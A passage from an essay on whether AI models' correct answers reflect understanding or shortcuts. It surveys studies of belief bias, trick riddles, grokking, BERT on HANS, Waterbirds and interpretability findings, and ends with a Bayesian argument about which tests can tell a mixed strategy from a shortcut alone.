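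The German students were taking a shortcut in the sense used here, because being famous abroad doesn't make a city large. They were still good at picking the larger city, and Gigerenzer seems right to credit them with that. But it would be strange to say that they understood the populations of American cities better than the Americans did. A pneumonia classifier that recognises hospitals also suits its environment, as long as it is used only in the hospitals where it was trained. Gigerenzer's view therefore supports crediting a system with competence within certain limits more than with understanding.

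A person may also know when not to use the rule. Someone who has heard of Chernobyl only because of the nuclear accident has good reason not to assume it's a large city. To set the rule aside, she has to know something about why it normally works.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues tested people and several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, on three kinds of logical problem. On the easiest, they asked what follows if, say, puddles are bigger than seas. People and models were usually right, whether or not the answer was believable. On syllogisms, people and all the models did better when logic and belief agreed.

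The third task was the Wason selection task. In the original version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, but people tend to choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally beat the people overall.

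Critics cited models' use of simple heuristics as a reason to doubt that models really reason. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the critics assume real reasoning ignores content, but human reasoning doesn't. They suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

Similar scores don't establish similar reasoning, however. On the Wason task, the models made different mistakes from people. They were less likely to choose the card that matched the rule and more likely to choose irrelevant cards. Lampinen and colleagues also mention two ways a model could have acquired belief bias. It might have learned to expect believable conclusions because this helps it predict text, much as the same expectation helps people in everyday life, or it might have copied the bad inferences in text that people wrote. In the second case, its mistakes would resemble ours but have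 a different explanation.

These models are several generations old, and their mistakes matter less now than the argument they prompted. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared people with three later models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 puzzles. The puzzles were similar to those in ARC but simpler, and each was built around a concept such as "above and below". The models and the people also had to state the rule they used, so the researchers could look for right answers based on wrong rules.

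In one puzzle, the solver must pick the middle colour from a row. A person gave almost exactly that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This happened to produce the right colour because the models received each colour as a number.

With software tools available, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's.

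The real gap could be smaller. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and if all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%. Probably some of them were, but not all. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't exploit the numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would. On the other hand, the rules seem to be a reasonable guide to what the models did, since they matched the models' answers in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

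Taken at face value, these results show a difference of degree. People also reach some right answers by unintended rules, and nobody withdraws the claim that they understand "above and below," so it would be inconsistent to withdraw the claim about o3 merely because it sometimes does the same. But someone who credited o3 with humanlike understanding because it scored as well as people should narrow that claim, because o3 and people differed in how often they reached right answers by using the intended concept.

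### Setting a heuristic aside

An opponent of the parity argument can accept all this and still say that people, unlike machines, notice when a heuristic doesn't apply. This difference would matter, because noticing this seems to require some grasp of what makes an answer right.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used 30 pairs of questions to test whether solvers look for a trick whenever a question sounds like a riddle. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which involves no trick, since Monday is three days after Friday. A solver who looks for one anyway will get the altered version wrong.

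Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while the 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. The models treated about half of the altered riddles as trick questions, and people treated about 12% that way. Memorisation seems to explain part of the models' difficulty, since the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong.

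Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose their strategy by the content of the question. But people also tend to take questions literally, and they often did so even when a riddle required otherwise. They also had unlimited time, while none of the models used the extended reasoning that many of them offer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still adapted to most of the altered questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how most of these models answer without extended reasoning than of what they can do.

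Setting a heuristic aside is a sign of understanding only if the system does it selectively. A system that refuses to take any riddle-like question literally is just using another shortcut, even if it looks insightful on a real riddle. People can do this too. In the experiments in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people noticed the mistake about Moses more often when the font was hard to read, but they were also less likely to answer an undistorted question correctly. The font had made them warier in general, not only better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones.

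### Whether reasoning models do it

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch a wrong first answer. This can help a lot on syllogisms. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, had models judge 1,280 syllogisms, either directly or step by step. The table shows the percentage of arguments that two of these models and the people in the 1983 study accepted as valid.

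| Argument | People | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56 | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, believable | 71 | 33 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the effect of belief on a scale from 0, where it makes no difference, to 1, where it determines every answer. When the models reasoned step by step, the effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. In the human data, the effect was 0.47. The comparison is rough because the people and the models judged different syllogisms, but anyone who cites belief bias to deny that these models can reason logically would have to say the same about people.

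Results from other tests of logic are more mixed. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) found belief bias in 12 of 14 models, with an average gap of 10.8 points between the easy and the hard cases. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 for one of the weaker ones. However, the paper counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so part of the gap may come from models rejecting valid arguments with nonsense conclusions.

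*DERELAB* (2026) found that models stuck to an earlier conclusion despite new evidence against it, to a significant degree, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but extended reasoning suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B. By contrast, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to ignore plausibility but often used their step-by-step reasoning to justify the believable answer.

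*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that models given 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles usually stuck to the reasoning that suited the originals. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that o3 and Qwen3-32B did the same with altered mathematics problems and logic puzzles, overriding conditions that the question stated explicitly. So a model can use extra reasoning steps to resist a habit or to follow it at greater length.

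A question about a car wash shows why one right answer isn't enough to tell which has happened. Someone wants to get their car washed 100 metres away and must decide whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports that six of seven models preferred walking and one, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving.

For GPT-OSS-120B, the need to bring the car apparently outweighed the misleading distance cue at 100 metres without removing its influence. The researchers varied the distance for trips to a coffee shop and a car wash. A longer distance weakens the case for walking to the coffee shop, but it shouldn't matter for the car wash, because the car has to be there. Yet in all seven models, the preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car only lowered that preference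 by a roughly constant amount. However, the researchers measured which word each model was inclined to choose immediately, so reasoning might have changed the result.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, avoided it only 23.8% of the time. Some models noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions. These figures don't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that had made a strong model fail.

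If noticing the problem were enough for understanding, GLM-5.1 would deserve credit for many questions it got wrong. It probably deserves some credit, since it recognised the fact that mattered. But someone who followed its advice and used the slotted spoon would still have ended up without water. We therefore have to reject the claim that it understands how to carry out the task, even if we can still say that it knows what a slotted spoon can hold.

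### Correction and warning

Another difference might be that people correct themselves when someone points out a mistake. A person who has just said "two" will usually laugh and admit the error as soon as she hears the name Noah.

A general warning is much less effective. In experiments on the Moses illusion, researchers usually tell people beforehand that some questions will contain a mistake, and many people still miss it. Instructions that stress logic tend to reduce belief bias without removing it. Lampinen and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for good performance on the Wason task, but those participants did no better than the others. The researchers also cite earlier work in which academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version.

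Models respond to warnings about as unevenly as people do. Wu and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt prevented a large share of the mistakes, and Lampinen and colleagues greatly reduced one model's bias on the easiest task by showing it a few examples. But *Abstract Activation Spaces* describes how telling a model to ignore plausibility may not be enough. Continuing to make mistakes after a warning doesn't show that a system understands nothing, since many mathematicians do the same.

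Corrections can also last longer in people than in models. A person corrected about Noah may remember it for years, whereas a model that accepts a correction in one conversation can make the same mistake in the next, unless something carries the correction over. This is a good reason to trust the model less, but not to say that it understood nothing in the first conversation, since someone with severe amnesia can understand an explanation and forget it within minutes.

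### What else we know about them

The best reply to the parity argument is that we have plenty of other evidence about people. Someone who misses the mistake about Moses can usually retell the story of the flood and say who built the Ark, so the illusion doesn't make us doubt that she knows the story. With a machine, the test that revealed the shortcut may have removed the only evidence we had.

Similar evidence sometimes exists for machines. When models had noticed a trap but gone along with it, Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact again without the misleading task, and the models could often supply it. This is much like finding that a reader who missed the mistake about the Atlantic knows which ocean is largest. Both the reader and the models have the knowledge and use it in some settings, so narrowing the attribution of understanding seems fairer than withdrawing it.

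Even then, we can judge more confidently how far to narrow the attribution for a person. If she knows who built the Ark, we can guess a good deal about what else she knows, because we have met many people who know such things. We have less experience of how knowledge fits together in a language model. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models differ from people in how they use several quite different mechanisms in parallel, so a correct answer about slotted spoons may be a poor guide to how a model will handle a question about colanders.

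The parity argument can't make up for missing evidence. We still credit people with understanding the Ark story because they can show it in other ways, and the chemistry student could regain that credit by explaining a reaction in her own words. A machine needs comparable successes of its own to be credited with understanding.

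## Shortcuts and genuine strategies working in one model

A model that gets a question wrong because of a shortcut may also contain a procedure that would have got it right. Researchers who look inside neural networks have repeatedly found both in the same system, from a tiny network that adds numbers to commercial language models. Anyone who shows that a system uses a shortcut must therefore still find out whether it also has a genuine strategy, and what happens when the two disagree.

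### A method hidden behind memorised answers

The network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 memorised its training sums first and learned to calculate later. Memorisation isn't strictly a shortcut, because it doesn't depend on a cue, but like a shortcut it gives right answers on the usual cases in a way that doesn't carry over to others. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured how much the network relied on memory and on calculation at each stage of training.

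They could do this because memorisation and calculation affect the network's scores for the possible answers differently. Calculation produces scores that rise and fall in regular waves, and the finished network used waves of only five frequencies. Memorised answers follow no such pattern, so describing them takes waves of many frequencies. Deleting the five frequencies should therefore stop the calculation but barely affect the memorised answers, while deleting everything else should leave only the calculation.

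Nanda and colleagues made both deletions throughout training and found three phases.

| Passes through the training sums | Training sums | New sums | What happened inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 | Soon right | Mostly wrong | The network memorised the answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Right | Mostly wrong | It gradually switched from memory to calculation |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Right | Right by the end | It shed the memorised answers |

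In the middle phase, the network's results hardly changed for about 8,000 passes. But deleting the five frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training sums, so it must have been calculating answers it had previously recalled. It still got new sums wrong because, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers badly disrupted the calculation. A teacher who tested the network on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only learned a list, although it had already formed a general method.

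She wouldn't have been completely wrong, since the calculation kept improving in the last phase. She would also have struggled to do better at the time, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by studying the finished network.

The mixture didn't last, because the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). Calculating needed smaller weights than memorising, so the penalty favoured the calculation once it worked. By the end, deleting the five frequencies left the network guessing, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved its performance. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never learned to solve new sums.

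*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) combines experiments and theory to explain how the waves emerge in a two-layer network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delayed jump and the same kind of calculation in a model that generates images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn quite different ways of adding. So a researcher who finds the method in one network can't assume that another uses it, even if both get every sum right.

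### A strategy built on the shortcut

Memory and calculation were separate enough that one could disappear and leave the other working better. Later work on BERT and word overlap shows that shortcuts and genuine strategies aren't always this separate.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the last layer. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, they scored from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the networks as falling into two groups on the overlap pairs, one that used syntax with some success and one that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words.

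A single network need not settle on one strategy. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found a mixture inside one BERT. They looked for parts they could switch off without much changing its answers on MNLI. The relevant parts were its 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search 12 times from different random starts. With half the parts switched off, all 12 reduced networks stayed within about three points of the full one on MNLI, but their scores on HANS pairs beginning with "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One reduced network was better at the "if" pairs, and another was better at pairs with swapped subjects and objects. When they switched off 70% of the parts, the networks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost every kind of HANS pair on which the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

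Nine heads appeared in all of the reduced BERT networks, both those that followed the overlap rule and those that did better, when almost none would be expected by chance. If BERT contained separate sets of heads for the shortcut and for grammar, competing as memory and calculation did, the two groups of networks should have shared few heads. The nine were already in place before BERT began to improve on HANS, and four of them linked words that occurred in both sentences, as the overlap rule requires.

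When Bhaskar and colleagues switched off three of these heads in BERT, accuracy on the HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. If the heads had served only the shortcut, switching them off should have improved accuracy on HANS. Other heads had evidently learned to use their output.

This makes sense given the task. To see that "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", a reader also has to notice that the same two people appear in both sentences. Matching words is a shortcut only if the model does nothing more. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads a heuristic core, and BERT did better by adding to it rather than replacing it.

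So we can't always tell what a system would do without its shortcut, because removing the shortcut's parts may also remove the genuine strategy. BERT's strategy was also incomplete, since even the full network got only 33% of the "if" pairs right. Bhaskar and colleagues found broadly similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other models of that period, but warned that much larger models might learn differently.

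### Birds on the wrong background

Some networks have a genuine strategy that works well unless the cue interferes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures.

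They trained networks on several versions and tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

| Training pictures | Ordinary pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
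| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never seen a bird on the wrong background, and it did worse than guessing on its hardest group. With the scenery removed, however, it told the birds apart almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. A tester who had only the first result might have wrongly concluded that it recognised nothing but scenery. The network did have the ability to tell the birds apart, though it may not have learned this from Waterbirds, because all these networks had earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

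Kirichenko and colleagues also found that they could closely approximate the network's score for a whole picture by adding its scores for the background and the bird. The network therefore seems to combine the evidence from both rather than select one, so a sufficiently waterlike background outweighs the bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the network's last layer, which determines how much each feature counts towards the answer, on a small set of pictures in which background no longer predicted the bird. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, presumably because the background had helped the network classify the usual pictures.

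The repair is weaker evidence about the original network than the grey pictures are, because the researchers had to retrain the last layer on which features to count. It shows that the network had the information, but earlier sections argued that information a system doesn't use counts little toward understanding. The network that scored 94% on grey backgrounds used its information about birds without further training.

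The intended features aren't always there to recover. In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network relied entirely on the digit, and retraining couldn't reliably make it use the vehicle. In a third experiment, an ImageNet network that usually relied on texture chose by shape in 21.4% of cases where the two conflicted. Retraining the last layer raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on pictures without the usual textures gave 81.4%.

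### Several routes in larger language models

Large language models can contain many more mechanisms. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model worked out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, the researchers could see and manipulate an internal step at which it represented Texas.

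This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". But it doesn't rule out that such an association works alongside the step through Texas. Both routes would give the same answer, so nobody could tell from the answer how much each contributed.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which researchers found Claude 3.5 using two pathways to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One responded to "plays" and "sport" by making every sport more likely, including football. The other responded to the name by making basketball much more likely and suppressing the alternatives. The first pathway would be unreliable on its own, but here it helps. A mixture of good and bad pathways causes trouble only when they favor different answers.

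Othello-GPT also combines mechanisms. It represents the board, and it has parts that track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late on, such as moves to edge squares. Favouring these moves is a shortcut, because an edge move isn't legal just because the game is nearly over. This fits Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that the model relies on simpler rules near the end of a game.

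These examples come from particular prompts or a board game. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues looked for a more general way to separate mechanisms. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Merullo's team asked how much a model's average error rises after a slight change to a given weight. The average rises sharply if many different inputs use that weight, but barely changes if only one memorised passage uses it, even though the error on that passage rises sharply.

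Removing the parts that mattered little on average made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory. The model could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. So at least some of what it recites comes from different parts than its reasoning does, which makes it more like the modular addition network than like BERT.

That doesn't mean the method separates shortcuts from understanding. Remembering a fact isn't a shortcut when the question is about that fact, and a shortcut that works on many inputs, like word overlap, could easily be among the parts Merullo and colleagues kept.

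### Four questions about a mixture

Beckmann and Queloz cite two 2025 studies of how language models judge syllogisms, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Valentino and colleagues. Both found a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but also found that mechanisms responding to the argument's content override it. For example, a model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about apples, edible fruits and fruits.

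Those two arguments are not perfectly comparable, because one concludes that *some* apples are institutions and the other that *all* apples are fruits. The "some" conclusion follows only if there are any apples, which traditional logic assumes. But the general finding agrees with the belief bias in the previous section, and it adds evidence of what the model was doing when belief interfered, which scores can't provide.

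Whether such a model understands logical validity depends on whether it has a genuine strategy, whether that strategy would be enough on its own, whether it determines the answer when it conflicts with a shortcut, and whether the model can select between the two.

In this case the model seems to have a genuine strategy that responds to the form of the argument, which is what makes an argument valid. This is enough to refute the claim that the model has only associations between words. It doesn't show that the model can judge arguments, because a circuit might process the form correctly and have almost no effect on the answer.

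To test whether the circuit is enough on its own, researchers could switch off the content-based mechanisms and see how many syllogisms the model still gets right. They might also use made-up words, which the model should have few beliefs about, much as Kirichenko and colleagues used grey backgrounds. If the model did well, we could say that it can judge validity when the content doesn't distract it. But switching off the content-based mechanisms might fail as a test for the same reason it failed with BERT, because if the logical circuit uses information they produce, the circuit could be damaged too.

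When the two conflict, the logical circuit sometimes fails to determine the answer, and how often varies with the model. The earlier figures for Qwen2.5-32B suggest that "drowned out" can be too strong. When answering directly, the model accepted 61% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 2% of invalid ones, so something that responded to logic was raising acceptance despite the effect of belief. Whether or not the same circuit was responsible, a genuine strategy can affect a model's answers even if it often fails to determine them.

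It is much harder to say whether a model can choose between the two strategies. When the same model worked step by step, it made fewer mistakes on both valid and invalid arguments, so it had become better at logic rather than just more inclined to call arguments valid. It may have noticed the conflict between logic and belief and set belief aside. Or writing out the steps may have given the logical circuit more opportunities to affect the answer, without any part of the model comparing the two.

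Better evidence of choice would be a model that, given the same argument, relied on plausibility when asked whether the conclusion was true and on form when asked whether it followed. The bird network shows that a system can get conflicts right without this ability. After retraining, the bird usually outweighed the background, but the network was still only adding up scores, and the researchers had changed how much each score counted.

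So a "yes" to one question doesn't settle the next. A strategy that is present and would work on its own supports a claim about what the model can do in favourable conditions. The unqualified claim that a model can tell valid arguments from invalid ones implies that it does so even when the conclusion is unbelievable, which requires the strategy to override the shortcut when the two conflict. The model's ability to choose between them matters most in untested cases, because a model that can recognise a misleading cue might resist one that its training never included.

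### Does interference leave the attribution intact?

Some people would say the syllogism results don't count against the model's understanding at all. They can distinguish competence, the knowledge behind a capacity, from performance, what the system does. On this reading, the logical circuit is the competence, and the content-based mechanisms only interfere with its expression.

People experience interference like this too. If someone shows you the word "red" printed in green and asks you to name the colour of the ink, you will probably hesitate and may say "red". Nobody concludes that you don't understand colours. You know the right answer, but a strong reading habit interferes with giving it.

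The modular addition network provides the best support for this reading in a machine. In the middle phase of training, it had a general method but got new sums wrong because the memorised answers interfered. Removing interference by deletion teaches the network nothing, so any ability it shows afterwards must have been there already. The same is true of the bird network on a grey background. It would be a mistake to say that either system lacked the ability.

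However, this reading needs limits, or it could excuse almost any failure. A large model may contain traces of many procedures, and a defender could call each one a competence that something else keeps from showing. A reasonable requirement is that the procedure works reliably once the interference is gone, without help that supplies the missing knowledge. By that standard, the calculation in the addition network deserves very little credit after 1,500 passes, when it had only begun to form, and much more after 9,000.

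Interference from outside a system also differs from interference by the mechanism that usually produces its answers. If drilling in the street makes a student do badly in an exam, the noise had nothing to do with the earlier good marks that made people think she understood the subject. But if a model has been getting syllogisms right largely because their conclusions were believable, the mechanism that interferes on the hard cases is the same one that produced its correct answers on the easy ones. The logical circuit may justify saying that the model has some grasp of validity, but not the original claim that its good score came from that grasp.

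Beckmann and Queloz draw a less reassuring conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms" and compare its answers to the verdicts of an enormous committee whose members differ greatly in expertise, work mostly in isolation and seem to have no chair. A right answer doesn't reveal whether expert mechanisms or crude heuristics produced it. Even when researchers know that the model contains an expert mechanism, other mechanisms may override it on the next question. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think that understanding mixed with heuristics doesn't warrant the trust we give to minds that unify what they know under a few principles.

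They agree that human minds are mixtures too, but they think people differ from models in being able to override a heuristic. The evidence in the previous section suggests that people use this ability rather unevenly.

They explicitly allow that the mixture need not undermine the claim that these models understand. Their point is about how far we can rely on that understanding. They and someone who defends the competence can therefore agree that interference leaves it intact and that relying on it would be unwise. The two sides disagree only if saying that a system understands something also means that we can trust its answers about it.

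In ordinary life, a doctor with a puzzling patient who asks whether her model understands diagnosis often wants to know whether to act on its answer. Learning that the model contains a sound diagnostic circuit won't help her much. A researcher who wants to know what training can produce has good reason to care about the circuit itself. It seems best to give the researcher the claim that the model contains a method for diagnosing the disease, and the doctor the separate claim that its answers depend on that method in patients like hers. Finding a shortcut leaves the first claim standing if there is independent evidence for it, but puts the second in doubt.

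The low level of trust needn't be permanent. The addition network became trustworthy, at least for addition modulo 113, once it lost its memorised answers, and retraining one layer made the bird network much more reliable on misleading backgrounds. But in both cases people knew which strategy they wanted the network to use. The doctor may not know which features of her patient the model should use, which would make the right ones much harder to strengthen.

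### Can many heuristics add up to understanding?

So far, the genuine strategy and the heuristics have been separate. Research on ordinary arithmetic raises the possibility that a genuine strategy could consist entirely of heuristics. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, work by several teams, including Nikankin and colleagues, indicates that language models add numbers by combining many independent heuristics.

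Their example is how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another computes its last digit, 5, and a third computes its last two digits, 95. Together they produce the answer 95.

Neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough on its own. The estimate of 92 is three too low, and many numbers end in 5. Together they give the answer if the estimate is less than five out, because only one number that close has the right last digit. Of 85, 95 and 105, the nearest to 92 is 95. An estimate of 89 would have pointed to 85 instead. If the last two digits were known, the estimate could be out by almost 50, because the next candidates would be −5 and 195.

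Each part of this method works from the numbers in the sum, which determine the correct answer, so it would be wrong to call the parts shortcuts. The estimate is a heuristic in the same harmless sense as rounding 398 and 204. Having several parts doesn't count against understanding either. A child who adds in columns also combines a table of small sums with a rule for carrying, and the addition network that Beckmann and Queloz credit with principled understanding needs all five of its frequencies.

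A network with five parts still differs from one with five hundred. All five frequencies in that network do the same calculation at different speeds, and each contributes to every possible sum. A model could instead have hundreds of rules that each cover a small range of numbers, such as "if one number is in the thirties and the other is in the high fifties, say something in the nineties". With enough of these rules, it could get every two-digit sum right, but it would have come close to memorising the table. The narrower the rules, the more the model resembles Block's machine with its stored conversations.

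This is a matter of degree, so it matters how many rules there are, how many cases each one covers, and what else the rules let the model do. Someone who understands addition can see that 36 + 59 must equal 59 + 36, and that taking 59 from 95 leaves 36. If a set of rules produced correct sums but didn't help the model answer questions like these, it would be fair to say that the model knows how to add, over whatever range the rules cover, but understands little about addition.

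Othello-GPT suggests another way heuristics could contribute to understanding. Some of its many small rules update particular squares only in particular situations, for instance when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. No such rule describes Othello in general. But if enough of them together keep the model's representation of the board accurate, and the model uses that representation to choose its moves, then it is tracking the board, even if it does so piecemeal. The parts of the model that favour edge squares late in the game are no cruder than these rules, but they are shortcuts because they rely on the stage of the game instead of the position of the discs.

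## Which tests separate defeat from narrowing

A system that fails because of a shortcut may also have a genuine strategy, so the failure alone doesn't show whether to withdraw the attribution of understanding or narrow it. Researchers need a test on which a system with both would do better than a system with only the shortcut, but the best-known kind of test usually doesn't distinguish the two systems.

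### Conflict and removal

In a cue-conflict test, the cue points to a wrong answer, as word overlap does in half of HANS. A system that reliably fails such a test is following the cue over the right answer. In a cue-removed test, the cue is absent, so the result depends on what the system can do without it. Kirichenko and colleagues ran this kind of test by putting their birds on a plain grey background. Pfungst used both tests on Clever Hans, removing the cue with blinders and creating a conflict with deliberate movements at the wrong tap.

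A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a network gets ordinary cases right, and we think three explanations are equally likely: it has only a genuine strategy, it has only a shortcut, or it has both and follows the shortcut when they conflict. Its chance of failing a cue-conflict test is 0.05 with only a genuine strategy, 0.95 with only a shortcut, and 0.90 with both.

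If the network fails, Bayes' theorem says to multiply each starting probability by the chance of failure on that explanation, then divide by the total. For the shortcut alone, the thirds cancel and leave

0.95 / (0.05 + 0.95 + 0.90) = 0.50.

We then test the network with the cue removed. Its chance of passing is 0.95 if it has only a genuine strategy, 0.10 if it has only a shortcut, and 0.90 if it has both. The table shows the probabilities at each stage.

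| Explanation | At the start | After failing the cue-conflict test | If it then passes the cue-removed test | If it then fails the cue-removed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine strategy only | 33% | 3% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Shortcut only | 33% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Both, shortcut wins conflicts | 33% | 47% | 85% | 9.5% |

Failing the cue-conflict test nearly rules out the explanation that the network has only a genuine strategy, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two explanations. Whether the failure defeats the attribution of understanding or only narrows it therefore depends on the second test. Someone who concludes from the cue-conflict test alone that the network has only a shortcut has a roughly even chance of being wrong.

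The cue-removed test isn't enough on its own either. If the network had taken only that test and passed, "genuine strategy only" would stand at 49% and "both" at 46%, so we wouldn't know whether a misleading cue would lead it to a wrong answer.

The calculation assumes that the two results are independent given each explanation, meaning that once we know which strategies the network has, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on the other. That would be false if, for example, the tester edited both sets of pictures with the same software and the editing itself caused errors. The network would then tend to fail both tests for the same irrelevant reason, and the second failure would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

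Real networks can also perform alike on one test and differently on the other. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, trained BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about pairs of number lists. One task was to say whether the first list began with a larger number than the second. Another, much harder task was to say whether the first five numbers of either list had a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13. They planted a cue in the training data for both tasks, so that a stray 1 went with "yes" and a stray 2 with "no".

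They then measured how often BERT's answers agreed with the cue when the cue was right only half the time. The figure was 98.6% for comparing numbers and 97.9% for divisibility, so BERT must have followed the cue in at least 97% and 96% of the cases where the cue was wrong. But on lists without planted cues, BERT got 94.5% of the comparisons right and only 49.9% of the divisibility questions, which is no better than guessing. BERT had therefore learned to compare numbers, even though it nearly always followed the cue when there was one, but had learned nothing useful about divisibility.

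### Cues that nobody removed

A cue-removed test removes only the cues the tester knows about. Ravichander and colleagues had planted a second cue in the same lists, which depended on whether certain numbers near the end matched. They then retrained BERT with three methods designed to stop it using the first cue. The simplest gives less weight in training to examples whose answers the first cue predicts correctly.

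On the divisibility task, agreement with the first cue fell to about 50% with two of the methods, as it would for a network that had learned the arithmetic. But agreement with the second cue rose from 69% to over 99%, and BERT still guessed when neither cue was present. Across six tasks and three methods, reliance on the second cue rose in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions all used the same method.

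The researchers also tried planting only the first cue. Even after they trained BERT not to use it, its accuracy was still between 49.9% and 52.8% on the two hardest tasks, so BERT had no hidden ability for the debiasing to reveal. The data sets were small and artificial, and BERT was already old in 2023, although a larger model, DeBERTa, gave similar results.

In the illustrative calculation, suppose a second cue raises a shortcut-only network's chance of passing the cue-removed test from 0.10 to 0.80. A pass after the first failure would then leave "shortcut only" at 47% and "both" at 50%, so this apparently good evidence for narrowing would settle almost nothing.

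### Cases that no longer look normal

Removing a cue can also damage a test case for a system that never used that cue. This problem matters in the long dispute over whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often classified these pictures by texture, while people more often used shape.

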